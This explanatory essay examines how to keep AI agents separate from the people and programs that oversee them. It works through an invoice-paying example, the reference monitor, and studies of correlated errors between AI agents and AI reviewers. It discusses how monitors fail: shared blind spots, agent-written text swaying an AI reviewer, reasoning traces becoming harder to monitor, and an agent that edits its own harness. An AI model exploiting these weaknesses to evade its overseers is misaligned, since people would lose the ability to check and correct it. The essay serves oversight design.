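# Separating AI agents from the systems that oversee them

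## What it means to separate acting from overseeing

Separating acting from overseeing means giving one party the power to do something and another the power to check it. Organisations that handle money do this routinely, for example by having a clerk prepare a payment and a manager sign it. This guards against mistakes, which a second person may notice, and against abuse, which is harder when it takes two people to commit. Computer security has had its own version since the early 1970s. Companies now give AI agents work that clerks and programmers used to do, so they have to decide who or what checks the agent and how independent that checker is.

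### Agents and the software around them

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as files, programs and payment systems. The model cannot do this alone. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes a language model as taking in text and producing text, keeping no memory between calls and stopping after one answer. The model can write a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry it out. That software, called the harness, is ordinary program code that gives the model information, runs the tools it requests, returns the results and determines when to stop. The whole sequence of steps on a task is the agent's trajectory.

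Bigger tasks often involve several agents. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent creates or instructs to do part of its task. Unlike a simple tool, a sub-agent reasons for itself and can use tools and call further sub-agents. According to Hugging Face, the agent that calls it does not need to know how it works internally. Engineers like this because it keeps the parts simple, but anyone who has to check the work may find a result with no account of how the sub-agent reached it.

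The term "harness" has no settled meaning, and some products use it for everything except the model. Two broader terms help distinguish acting from overseeing. The acting system is everything that chooses and carries out actions: the model, its instructions, memory, tools and sub-agents. An overseer is any person, program or body that observes, judges, stops or sets rules for that system. A harness can fall under both terms. It carries out the model's tool calls, but Cloudflare, which offers a platform for running agents, also lists approval flows among the things a harness usually handles. The software that carries out actions therefore often includes the checkpoint for approving them.

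### Five functions of oversight

Suppose a company uses an agent to check and pay supplier invoices. The agent can pay up to 10,000 euros on its own, but a separate reviewer must approve any larger payment. The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The reviewer is an overseer and may be an employee or another program.

Overseeing this agent involves five jobs. One is seeing what it does, which takes more than reading its reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a reviewer who opens the invoice and the bank statement has better evidence than one who reads only the agent's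 own account of the invoice.

Someone has to judge what the agent did, and that requires a standard. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test as written, although the company thought the model's solution was better for the user. The judgment depended on whether the standard was the written policy or the customer's interest.

Being able to stop an action is separate from being able to see or judge it. A reviewer who receives a list of Tuesday's payments on Friday can see and judge them but can't stop them. In the invoice arrangement, the reviewer can stop payments above 10,000 euros, because the money isn't sent until the reviewer agrees.

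Somebody also set the limit at 10,000 euros, decided which suppliers the company deals with, and can change both. Setting the rules happens rarely, but it still matters, because a reviewer who faithfully enforces a limit provides no protection if the acting system can raise it.

Answering for the result comes last. If the company pays an invoice it should not have paid, someone has to explain the loss and bear it. The law does not let the company pass this responsibility on to its software. Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

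An overseer can be separate from the acting system in some of these functions and entangled with it in others. The invoice reviewer can stop large payments. But if the reviewer's only evidence is a file the agent prepared, the reviewer depends on the agent to see what is happening, and the reviewer's judgement can be no better than the file. If the agent also maintains the list of approved suppliers, it helps set the rules. The same company answers for both the agent and the reviewer.

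A commercial design is uneven in the same way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs long tasks for customers. At first, the company kept the event log, the harness and the workspace where the model runs code in a single container, a sealed unit of computing. When a container failed, the log was lost too, and engineers could not easily tell what had gone wrong. Anthropic then moved the log outside the harness, made it so that entries can only be added, and put access credentials in a vault that code written by the model cannot reach. A dedicated intermediary fetches the credential for each outside service, and the harness never receives it.

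This makes it considerably easier to see what the model does, and also easier to stop it, since the model cannot use a key it does not have. The separation is weaker elsewhere. The harness still writes events to the log, so the log cannot include anything the harness doesn't send. One company also supplies the model, the harness, the log and the vault. Anthropic presents the redesign largely as an improvement in reliability and speed (the median wait for a first response fell by about 60 percent). The redesign does not settle who sets the rules or who bears the consequences of errors.

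### Separation of duties

Separation of duties, a rule accountants developed long before computers, means that whoever proposes a sensitive action may not also approve it. A familiar example is a cheque that needs two signatures. Under the fuller form of the rule, the work around an asset falls into four kinds (authorising transactions, holding the asset, keeping the records, and reconciling the records with reality), and no one person may do more than one. An employee who deposits cash should not also reconcile the bank statements, because they could then take money and hide the shortfall.

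Banks build the rule into their software as maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. One person, the maker, enters a transaction, and it takes effect only after a second person, the checker, confirms it. The reviewer in the invoice example is a checker for payments above 10,000 euros.

For smaller payments, the agent is both maker and checker. It authorises the payment, has access to the account, and very likely writes the record as well. An auditor would object to a human clerk having this combination of duties. Companies do tolerate it where separation is too expensive, and small firms often have no choice, but they then add compensating controls such as an audit trail, an independent reconciliation, or a supervisor's review of exceptions. These controls work after the event, so the company can still see and judge a payment but can't stop it.

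The maker-checker rule in accounting relies on the second person having independent judgment and their own job to lose. With human staff, that is usually a fair assumption unless they collude. Two programs may formally satisfy the rule and still make mistakes on the same invoices, a problem called correlated failure.

### The reference monitor

Computer security developed a stricter version of the idea because it faced a harder opponent. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same machines. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, identified the malicious user as the main unsolved danger. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop such a user, who already has legitimate access and writes programs to gain more.

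The panel's remedy was the reference monitor. Each time a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do, and allows or refuses it. The list is like a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. An authority outside both the program and the monitor sets these permissions.

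Anderson lists three design requirements for the checking mechanism. Some later accounts list four, counting separately a property that Anderson mentions only when discussing certification.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because its decisions can't be trusted if the programs it controls can alter it. In the invoice example, giving the agent permission to edit the file that holds the 10,000-euro limit would break this requirement, even if the agent never edited it.

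The check must be invoked on every attempt, including attempts by the operating system itself, as *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) makes explicit. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and fully testable. So if the company exempts urgent payments from review, the component that labels payments urgent becomes part of the control.

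The mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The second volume treats this as equivalent to being able to prove the mechanism correct. Failed attempts to break it are not enough. Anderson observes that when a team of hired attackers finds no way in, the owners still don't know whether their system is secure. A few lines of code that compare an amount with 10,000 meet the requirement, but an AI model that assesses the invoice is very far from what the panel intended.

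Some accounts list a fourth property, that the mechanism must be non-bypassable. Anderson includes this under certification, with the words "cannot be circumvented". A check that runs on every request through one route can still fail if requests can reach the system by another. Keeping credentials in a vault, as Anthropic does, helps prevent this.

The study applies its requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and people had broken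 into it repeatedly. A harness that contains the approval step along with everything else it does has the same problem. Either the approval code is a small part that the rest cannot touch, or the whole harness has to meet the requirements.

A reference monitor depends on the system identifying its users correctly and on the hardware working. It checks only permission, so it would let through a mistaken invoice for 9,000 euros as readily as a correct one. Permission gates, which allow or refuse each action an agent proposes, have the same strength and the same limit.

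### Managed element and manager

Engineers of self-managing software drew a similar distinction, but their concern was workload. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess worried that computing systems were becoming too complicated for even skilled administrators to install, tune and repair. They proposed building systems from units with two parts. The managed element does the ordinary work and could be a printer, a database or an entire application. The autonomic manager uses objectives supplied by people to monitor the element and its surroundings, analyse what it finds, plan a response and execute the plan.

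In their worked example, an accounting system receives an upgrade of five software modules. Minutes after installation, automated tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system reverts to the old version. A diagnostic component then studies the log files and the dependencies between modules, identifies the module at fault, and sends a report to a human developer. Software detects the problem, reverts the upgrade and finds the cause before any person hears of it, but people still set the objectives and fix the code.

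Nobody in this scheme suspects the managed element of misbehaving. The manager exists to relieve administrators, and it acts as well as checks, since executing a plan changes the system. Kephart and Chess therefore saw no harm in blurring the boundary between manager and element. They expected that the distinction might become purely conceptual or "melt away", leaving units with few constraints on their internal structure. That is probably fine for a self-tuning database, but in the invoice agent it would merge the part that pays and the part that controls payment into one program. An outsider would have no internal boundary to inspect, and Anderson's requirements would have no separate component to apply to.

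### Autonomy in execution and autonomy in governance

If software may take over some oversight functions, people need a principle for deciding which ones to keep. *AI Autonomous Governance*, a conceptual paper by Wei from August 2026, offers one. It distinguishes autonomy in execution, which concerns how to do a task once someone has fixed its goals and limits, from autonomy in governance, which concerns whether to do the task at all, whether the system has done it correctly, and what should happen when something goes wrong.

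The separation depends on who has the authority to set goals and constraints, not on who breaks the work into pieces. An agent that decides by itself to check delivery records before tax numbers, or to handle the oldest invoices first, is exercising autonomy in execution, however elaborate its plan. It crosses into governance if it decides that the company should value fast payment above accurate payment. Wei reserves for people the powers to set values, revise rules, and stop the system in an emergency without needing its consent.

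The distinction is useful because it does not shift as models improve. An agent can become far better at planning without acquiring new authority. But "governance" covers both functions that Wei would give the system and functions that Wei would withhold from it. Wei wants the system to review its plans, monitor its conduct and learn from its mistakes, which are all governance tasks by the paper's definition. The five functions make the division clearer. On Wei's view, routine seeing, judging and stopping may move inside the system, while rule-setting and the final stop stay outside, and responsibility for harm must be traceable to an identifiable party.

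Goals and methods are also hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose the agent concludes that a supplier with a long clean record needs only a light check. That could pass as an efficient way to do the job, or as a new rule about how much risk the company accepts. The paper's test is whether anyone with authority over the rules agreed to this. That is the right question, but Wei has not tried the test on a working system, and an agent that handles thousands of invoices will make many small choices of this kind that nobody thinks to ask about.

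### Three pressures on the invoice arrangement

So far the invoice example has one agent, one reviewer and one fixed limit. Delegation means handing over a task along with some authority to decide how to do it. With delegation, the reviewer could approve a payment based on reasoning by another agent whose work the reviewer never sees. Recursive orchestration, in which sub-agents create and direct further sub-agents, could put the agent that requests a payment and the agent that approves it under the same orchestrator. Runtime adaptation is a change that a system makes to its own memory, methods, structure or goals while in use. It could make the agent different from the one the company examined when it chose the 10,000-euro limit. Cloudflare already publishes an experimental example of an agent that edits its own harness.

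## What makes an overseer independent

An overseer is independent to the extent that its work does not depend on the system it oversees. Independence has five dimensions: access, information, errors, incentives and source of authority. An overseer that does well on any four of these can still be nearly useless if it does badly on the remaining one.

Engineers who check critical software have long distinguished between technical, managerial and financial independence. IEEE 1012, a standard from a professional engineering body, sets out these three kinds (*Who Verifies the Builder?*, 2026). An inspector can check much of this from contracts and an organisation chart. But two firms can fully meet the standard and still license the same AI model, in which case they share its blind spots (Ghanem, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026).

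### Five dimensions

Access concerns whether the agent can alter, switch off or instruct its overseer. Anderson's tamper-proof requirement covers the obvious failure, in which the agent edits its overseer's settings. A less obvious failure is possible when the overseer is also an AI model, because it reads text the agent has written, and that text may influence its verdict.

Independence of information depends on whether the overseer sees the facts or only the actor's account of them, such as a file that the invoice agent prepared. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who could have altered it unnoticed. From lowest to highest, the grades are the agent's own narrative, logs that the provider controls, signed records that an outside witness has countersigned, and records from sealed hardware that can prove which code produced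 them. Even a genuine record may be incomplete. The paper cites a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to set aside 82 because its readings might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit, so the record might describe only the first part of the page even though nobody had tampered with it.

Correlated failure occurs when an overseer makes the same errors as the agent it oversees. This is hard to notice because it looks like agreement. A reviewer who shares the agent's blind spots approves a bad invoice as confidently as a good one.

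An overseer's independence depends partly on who gains from an approval. A reviewer whose department earns a bonus for fast payment has a reason not to look closely, and so does an outside auditor who hopes to keep the contract. A reviewing model isn't paid, so the incentives that matter are those of the people who build and tune it. If they adjust the model whenever staff complain about delays, it will gradually become more lenient.

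An overseer's source of authority is whoever appoints it and can overrule or dismiss it. Ghanem and Al-Bander's lowest grade is self-review. Above it come a second team under the same boss, an outside firm that the audited organisation pays, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with an enforceable right of access. Their scale combines authority with incentives, but an overseer can have strong authority and poor incentives. For example, an internal auditor may have the board's full backing to stop payments and still own shares that lose value when she stops them.

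Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit the lowest of its grades for control of the auditor, shared components and evidence, on the ground that anyone seeking an undeserved approval needs to defeat only one of them. That is sensible against an opponent who can choose where to attack. For ordinary mistakes it is too harsh, as their own model shows. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's model family gets the lowest possible grade, yet they calculate that it would report 90 percent of the cases in which an operator had rewritten the log. (The figure follows from assumed parameters and is not a measurement.)

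Developers seldom document whether an agent's overseer is independent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 published agent artifacts, most of which described some kind of test, critic or reviewer. Only four clearly showed that the checker was independent, while 40 clearly showed how the system controlled tool use. Some of the other 59 may have had independent checkers that their developers didn't describe.

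### The arithmetic of shared errors

Errors are the one dimension that allows exact treatment. A bad payment goes out if the agent errs and the reviewer then misses the error:

P(bad payment passes) = P(agent errs) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the agent erred)

The second factor is easy to get wrong. It is the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes, which may be quite different from the miss rate on mistakes in general. The same quantity can be written with the two overall error rates:

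P(bad payment passes) = P(agent errs) × P(reviewer errs) + covariance

The covariance is the amount by which the overlap between their errors exceeds what chance would produce.

Suppose the agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 2 percent of them, or 20, wrong. The reviewer has a 10 percent error rate, meaning that on 100 of the invoices the reviewer would miss a mistake if there were one. If those 100 are unrelated to the agent's 20, they include a tenth of the agent's mistakes, and 2 bad payments pass.

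Now suppose the reviewer misses 60 percent of the cases that fooled the agent, so 12 bad payments pass. The product of the two error rates is still 0.002, and the covariance adds 0.010. The agent still errs on 2 percent of cases and the reviewer on 10 percent, so a company that tested them separately would not notice the change. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.24, where 0 means unrelated.

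Ghanem tests for this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors someone else planted. A result of 1 indicates independence, and the invoice example gives 6. The ratio applies to one pair of reviewer and agent, so a reviewer may be independent of one agent but not of another. The source of the test errors therefore matters a great deal. According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make.

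Some overlap in errors is almost unavoidable. Ghanem draws on a result by the software-reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee, which shows that if some cases are hard for everyone, the covariance between two parties' errors is positive even when they have had no contact. A smudged total on a scanned invoice, for example, is hard for any reader. Sharing an AI model increases the overlap, because the patterns that led the agent to write something wrong also make it look right to the reviewer.

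Adding reviewers has limited benefit if they share a component. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which some faults get past every checker that shares a component. Suppose half of the agent's errors are of this kind and each reviewer independently misses a fifth of the rest. One reviewer then misses 60 percent of the errors, as before, and two together miss 52 percent. Adding more reviewers can't bring the share below 50 percent, so at least 10 bad payments in 1,000 get through. A single reviewer with unrelated errors and a 10 percent miss rate lets through 2. The fixed floor is an assumption of the model, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that correlations between pairs of reviewers give only an upper limit on it.

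### Programs that separate people wrote

The classic evidence predates language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently, and by the mid-1980s engineers had put a two-version form of it into the flap controls of the Airbus A310. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

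Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that they had good reason to trust.

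Six of the programs never failed, and all the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed. The overlap came from the problem itself rather than from students sharing a classroom, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, and more than one student remembered that the angle might be 180 degrees but forgot that it might be zero, or the reverse.

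Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small program, so they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it fails.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 joint failures in a million inputs, but the researchers counted 429. Switching supplier often made no difference. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had some failures, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake about the smallest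 circle that encloses three points.

Voting still protected well against unusual mistakes, but poorly against mistakes that many programs made. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues take this as strong support for the method, but the figures need careful reading because more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, which any two better ones outvote. Also, 27 of the 48 programs were flawless by themselves, so 10,296 of the groups contained at least two flawless members and could not fail.

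### Language models that make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer checking an AI agent is in much the same position as two of those programs, unless different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. With other factors held constant, models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

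A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, published a few months earlier, dealt with a difficulty in measuring such overlap. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by luck alone. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

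similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. One large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71 percent of questions and a large Llama model correct on 67 percent, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate.

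Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models, matching each with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that their mistakes became more alike as ability rose. This is a concern because people rely on AI judges most when models are too capable for people to check. The study does not establish the cause of this correlation, and it relied on multiple-choice tests.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Answers were correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people. A panel of k judges has the equivalent of k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a φ of 0.39, the nine judges had about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member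 71.8 percent, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases. Rewording the question hardly changed the result.

The task is partly a matter of opinion, and people's judgments overlap on it too, but Kohli estimates that human panels provide about twice as many independent votes. AI errors are also correlated on other kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. These studies make the assumption of unrelated errors very hard to defend, but none of them followed an agent and its reviewer through a company's real work, so the 60 percent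 in the invoice example remains an illustration.

### Four hard cases

**The same model under a different prompt.** The company could run the agent's model a second time, in a fresh conversation, and instruct it to act as a strict auditor. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers in a fresh conversation, they accepted 71 percent of the wrong ones. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had produced it itself. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because the model made the same or a compatible error 79 percent of the time.

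*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results for fresh conversations. On 30 documents with 150 planted errors, a review in a fresh conversation scored 28.6 percent on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, against 21.7 percent for a second review in the original conversation. The fresh review was not clearly better than a single review in the original conversation, which scored 27.1 percent. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment also cannot show whether a model overlooks its own errors.

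A new prompt can thus separate the reviewer's information from the agent's but leave most of their shared errors in place. A better procedure can remove some of these errors. Jin and colleagues had the model name a visible feature that would distinguish its answer from a rival, then had a fresh run look for that feature without seeing either answer. This lowered the rate of wrongly accepted answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that did not rely on the original answer.

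**A different model from the same company.** This is better than having a model check itself, though how much better depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much accuracy rises if a system keeps only the answers that a checker accepts. Models gained least from checking themselves, more from checking others in their family and most from checking other families. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the defects reviewers identified overlapped by 52 percent between reviews by the same model and by 37 to 46 percent between reviews by different models. In Kohli's panel, however, pairs from the same family were barely more alike than other pairs (0.44 against 0.39), and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies.

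Getting the reviewer model from a different supplier than the agent reduces the errors they share but doesn't eliminate them. It does more to reduce conflicts of interest and keep one company from controlling both models. A company that trains, hosts and updates both can weaken them with a single decision, and it loses sales if its reviewer often finds fault with its agent.

A fixed rule engine, such as a short program that compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, shares no training data with the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander work through the example of an agent that handles invoices. They conclude that such a program would catch every duplicate invoice with altered payee details, while an AI reviewer from the agent's own model family would catch only some of them.

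The program may still use the same data as the agent. If both read delivery records through a connection that cuts off long files, both will miss what was cut. The program and the agent may also share a misunderstanding if the person who wrote the rule and the person who configured the agent misread the supplier's contract in the same way. A rule also checks only what its author thought of. The monitoring company with the truncated readings also found 298 pages that had changed between visits, and a rule that compared only their length would have reported no change in 294 of them. In the formula, a rule's miss rate is close to zero for the errors it covers and 100 percent for the rest. If it covers 15 of the agent's 20 errors, it will miss the other 5 every time.

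**A person who reads only the agent's summary** looks like the best of the four reviewers on most dimensions. The agent can't edit her, she has her own training and her own job to protect, and her authority comes from the company. But she has no information of her own. If the agent misreads an order for 1,900 euros as one for 9,100, the summary will show that the invoice for 9,100 matches the order, and she will see nothing wrong. For errors the agent did not notice, her miss rate approaches 100 percent however careful she is, and nearly all 20 bad payments can pass. Reading the agent's verdict first also affects her judgement of whatever she checks afterwards, which is why Ghanem no longer counts such a reviewer's errors as independent of the machine's. Her attention is also limited. The missing information is easy to supply. The company can give her the original invoice and the delivery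 record, at least for a sample of payments, and have her decide before she sees the agent's conclusion.

### When the more independent overseer is worse

One might object that this favours strangers over experts, because a reviewer who shares nothing with the agent may know little about invoices, and an outsider usually sees less than an insider.

The formula accounts for competence because it uses the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's errors, whatever the cause. A reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the agent's but who misses 70 percent of everything lets 14 bad payments through, two more than the closely related reviewer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) argues more generally that lower correlation need not mean fewer shared errors, because accuracy also matters. There is a trade-off between accuracy and independence, since Kim and colleagues and Goel and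 colleagues both found that the most accurate models are also the most alike. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the panel of nine on every dataset, so one good judge may be better than a varied committee, provided the company has enough cases with known answers to identify the best judge.

The best test score isn't enough reason for a company to choose a reviewer. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at checking models from other families but little better at checking themselves, so a reviewer's competence helps more when the reviewer is from a different family than the model it checks. A high detection rate can also mislead, because a reviewer that rejects every invoice catches all the bad ones but rejects all the valid ones too. For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors report false alarms as well as detections.

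The complaint that outsiders see less is harder to answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer who can read that text can sometimes spot a bad intention before the model makes a payment it shouldn't. Outsiders often can't read it. But the model writes this text itself, and the text's value depends on how much of the model's real reasoning it includes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An overseer who depends on such text can therefore become less able to monitor an agent when the company upgrades the model, even if the overseer hasn't changed.

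A company can use both kinds of overseer. Suppose it keeps the well-informed reviewer who lets 12 bad payments pass and adds a second who works only from bank and delivery records. The second reviewer misses 40 percent of errors, four times the first one's overall rate, but its misses are unrelated to the first one's. Fewer than 5 bad payments in 1,000 then get past both. Under the earlier assumption about shared faults, adding a second copy of the first reviewer instead would let more than 10 through.

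## Whether a system can oversee itself

The reviewers considered so far were all separate from the agent, even if only by a fresh conversation. A company could instead have the invoice agent check its own payments against the company's rules. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that this would not be oversight, however well it worked. Sawaf, of the University of Edinburgh, submitted the paper to the journal *AI and Ethics* in May 2026. He calls governance reflexive when a party governs itself, and he applies his objection to AI companies as well as their models.

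### Sawaf's argument

His first premise is that governing is a relation between two parties, so one party cannot do it alone. He expects the objection that many activities can be reflexive, since a self-driving car still drives and a selfie is still a photograph. He answers that governing belongs with refereeing, licensing and auditing, where a judgement counts only because its authority comes from outside the party judged. A football team that officiates its own match therefore isn't refereeing at all.

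The second premise is that an evaluator will fail along with the system it evaluates if the two share a substrate. Sawaf uses "substrate" to mean the computing that both run on, though he usually adds that one company controls both. If the system drifts from its principles, its evaluation drifts too, and it has no outside standpoint from which to notice. He allows exceptions for evaluators that are trivially independent, like a thermostat measuring a room, and for those whose failures are independent of the system's. He thinks neither covers an AI system that judges its own behaviour.

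Sawaf then separates capability from legitimacy. He argues that a check is legitimate only if others can verify its account of what it did. He grants that an internal check might catch almost every violation and work faster than any outsider, but says this would not make it legitimate. Similarly, an audit by someone on the firm's payroll is not independent, however good it is. He concludes that judgement must sit outside the governed system.

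He proposes a separate layer of software between the AI system and its users. It would read what users send before the system receives it, and read the system's output before it reaches anyone or takes effect. The company that operates the AI could not build, host or maintain this layer. The layer would be accountable to another body, apply rules written by public authorities, keep pace with the system and leave its decisions open to inspection. In the invoice example, each payment instruction would pass through software that the company does not control.

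Sawaf reports no test of the layer. He leaves its technical design to a companion paper, and does not settle who would run it or how different countries would coordinate. He proposes a pass-or-fail standard that requires a framework to handle cases ranging from harm to a single user, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems that act without anyone's permission. He checks existing frameworks against this range and concludes that they all fail. He asserts that his own layer passes, but does not check it in the same way. The layer as described also falls short of his requirement that serious oversight reach the reasoning inside a system, because it monitors only what goes in and what comes out.

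### Objections to the premises

Towns, clubs and trade unions govern themselves, and few people find this incoherent. *Self-governing systems* (2025), by researchers at Imperial College London and Stanford, builds on work by Pitt and Ober on how citizens rule themselves. It defines a self-governing system as a group of otherwise independent members who pursue shared and private interests under rules they have agreed and can change. Under this definition, a group whose members hand every decision to an outside authority no longer governs itself. The outside judgement that Sawaf makes a condition of governing would therefore end self-government in such a group.

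Sawaf says that institutions that call themselves self-governing really spread authority across separate roles and operate under external oversight. He is half right, because the groups in *Self-governing systems* need more than one member but no outsider. Their rules must provide for monitoring that nobody can later deny, a way to settle disputes, and disciplinary procedures with a right of appeal, so that members can hold one another accountable. Oversight still involves two parties, but both belong to the group. The same is true of one of Sawaf's own precedents. He cites James Madison's *Federalist 51* for the principle that power cannot hold itself to account, but Madison's remedy was to divide one government into branches that restrain each other, such as a court that is independent of the executive but still part of the state.

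This leaves the weaker premise that one party must act and another must judge, though both may belong to the same organisation. A company cannot satisfy this premise just by giving two sub-agents different names. The members described in *Self-governing systems* are independent of one another, give informed consent to the rules and can leave. Sanctions such as terminating members who break the rules would also affect an AI differently from a person.

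Individuals are a harder case for Sawaf. A clerk who is tempted to approve a friend's invoice but stops because the rules forbid it has controlled her own conduct without a second party. Sawaf can decline to call this governing, but the clerk's restraint still prevented a bad payment. A company can't work out from the definition of "governing" how many bad payments a self-check will stop. Companies also want clerks with a conscience, but they still don't let them countersign their own cheques.

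One objection to the second premise is that shared failure is a matter of degree. Even the small models that checked their own answers in a fresh conversation rejected some of the wrong ones. Shared computing infrastructure is also a poor guide to whether two systems make the same errors. A rule engine on the same server as the agent makes few of the agent's mistakes, while a model that another company runs on another continent may make many of them.

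Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, offers a more exact account of what a self-check must miss. Let P(s) be what an agent perceives when it receives an input s. Two inputs look the same to the agent when

P(s) = P(s′)

Everything the agent does or reports about an input depends on the input only through P(s), so its reports about s and s′ are identical. Suppose the invoice agent reads "Möller" and "Moller" as the same supplier. It will describe its reading the same way whichever invoice it receives, so its description cannot show that the names differ. The result does not apply if the agent is shown both names together, because that is a new input. Otherwise, the agent can learn that it confuses the names only from someone who can tell them apart.

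That supports Sawaf for one class of errors. But Mahran also stresses that an agent may not use a distinction it is able to draw. An agent that can tell the names apart may still skip the comparison, and a self-check can catch the omission. What counts as "self" also depends on which components one includes in the system. If the company connects the model to its supplier register, the model's weights don't change, but the model and register together may distinguish names that the model alone could not.

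Sawaf says that even a system that evaluated itself flawlessly would not be governed. Since he assumes here that nothing fails, his conclusion must depend entirely on the third premise, that outsiders must be able to verify the check, and not on shared failure. But outsiders can sometimes verify a check that stays inside the system.

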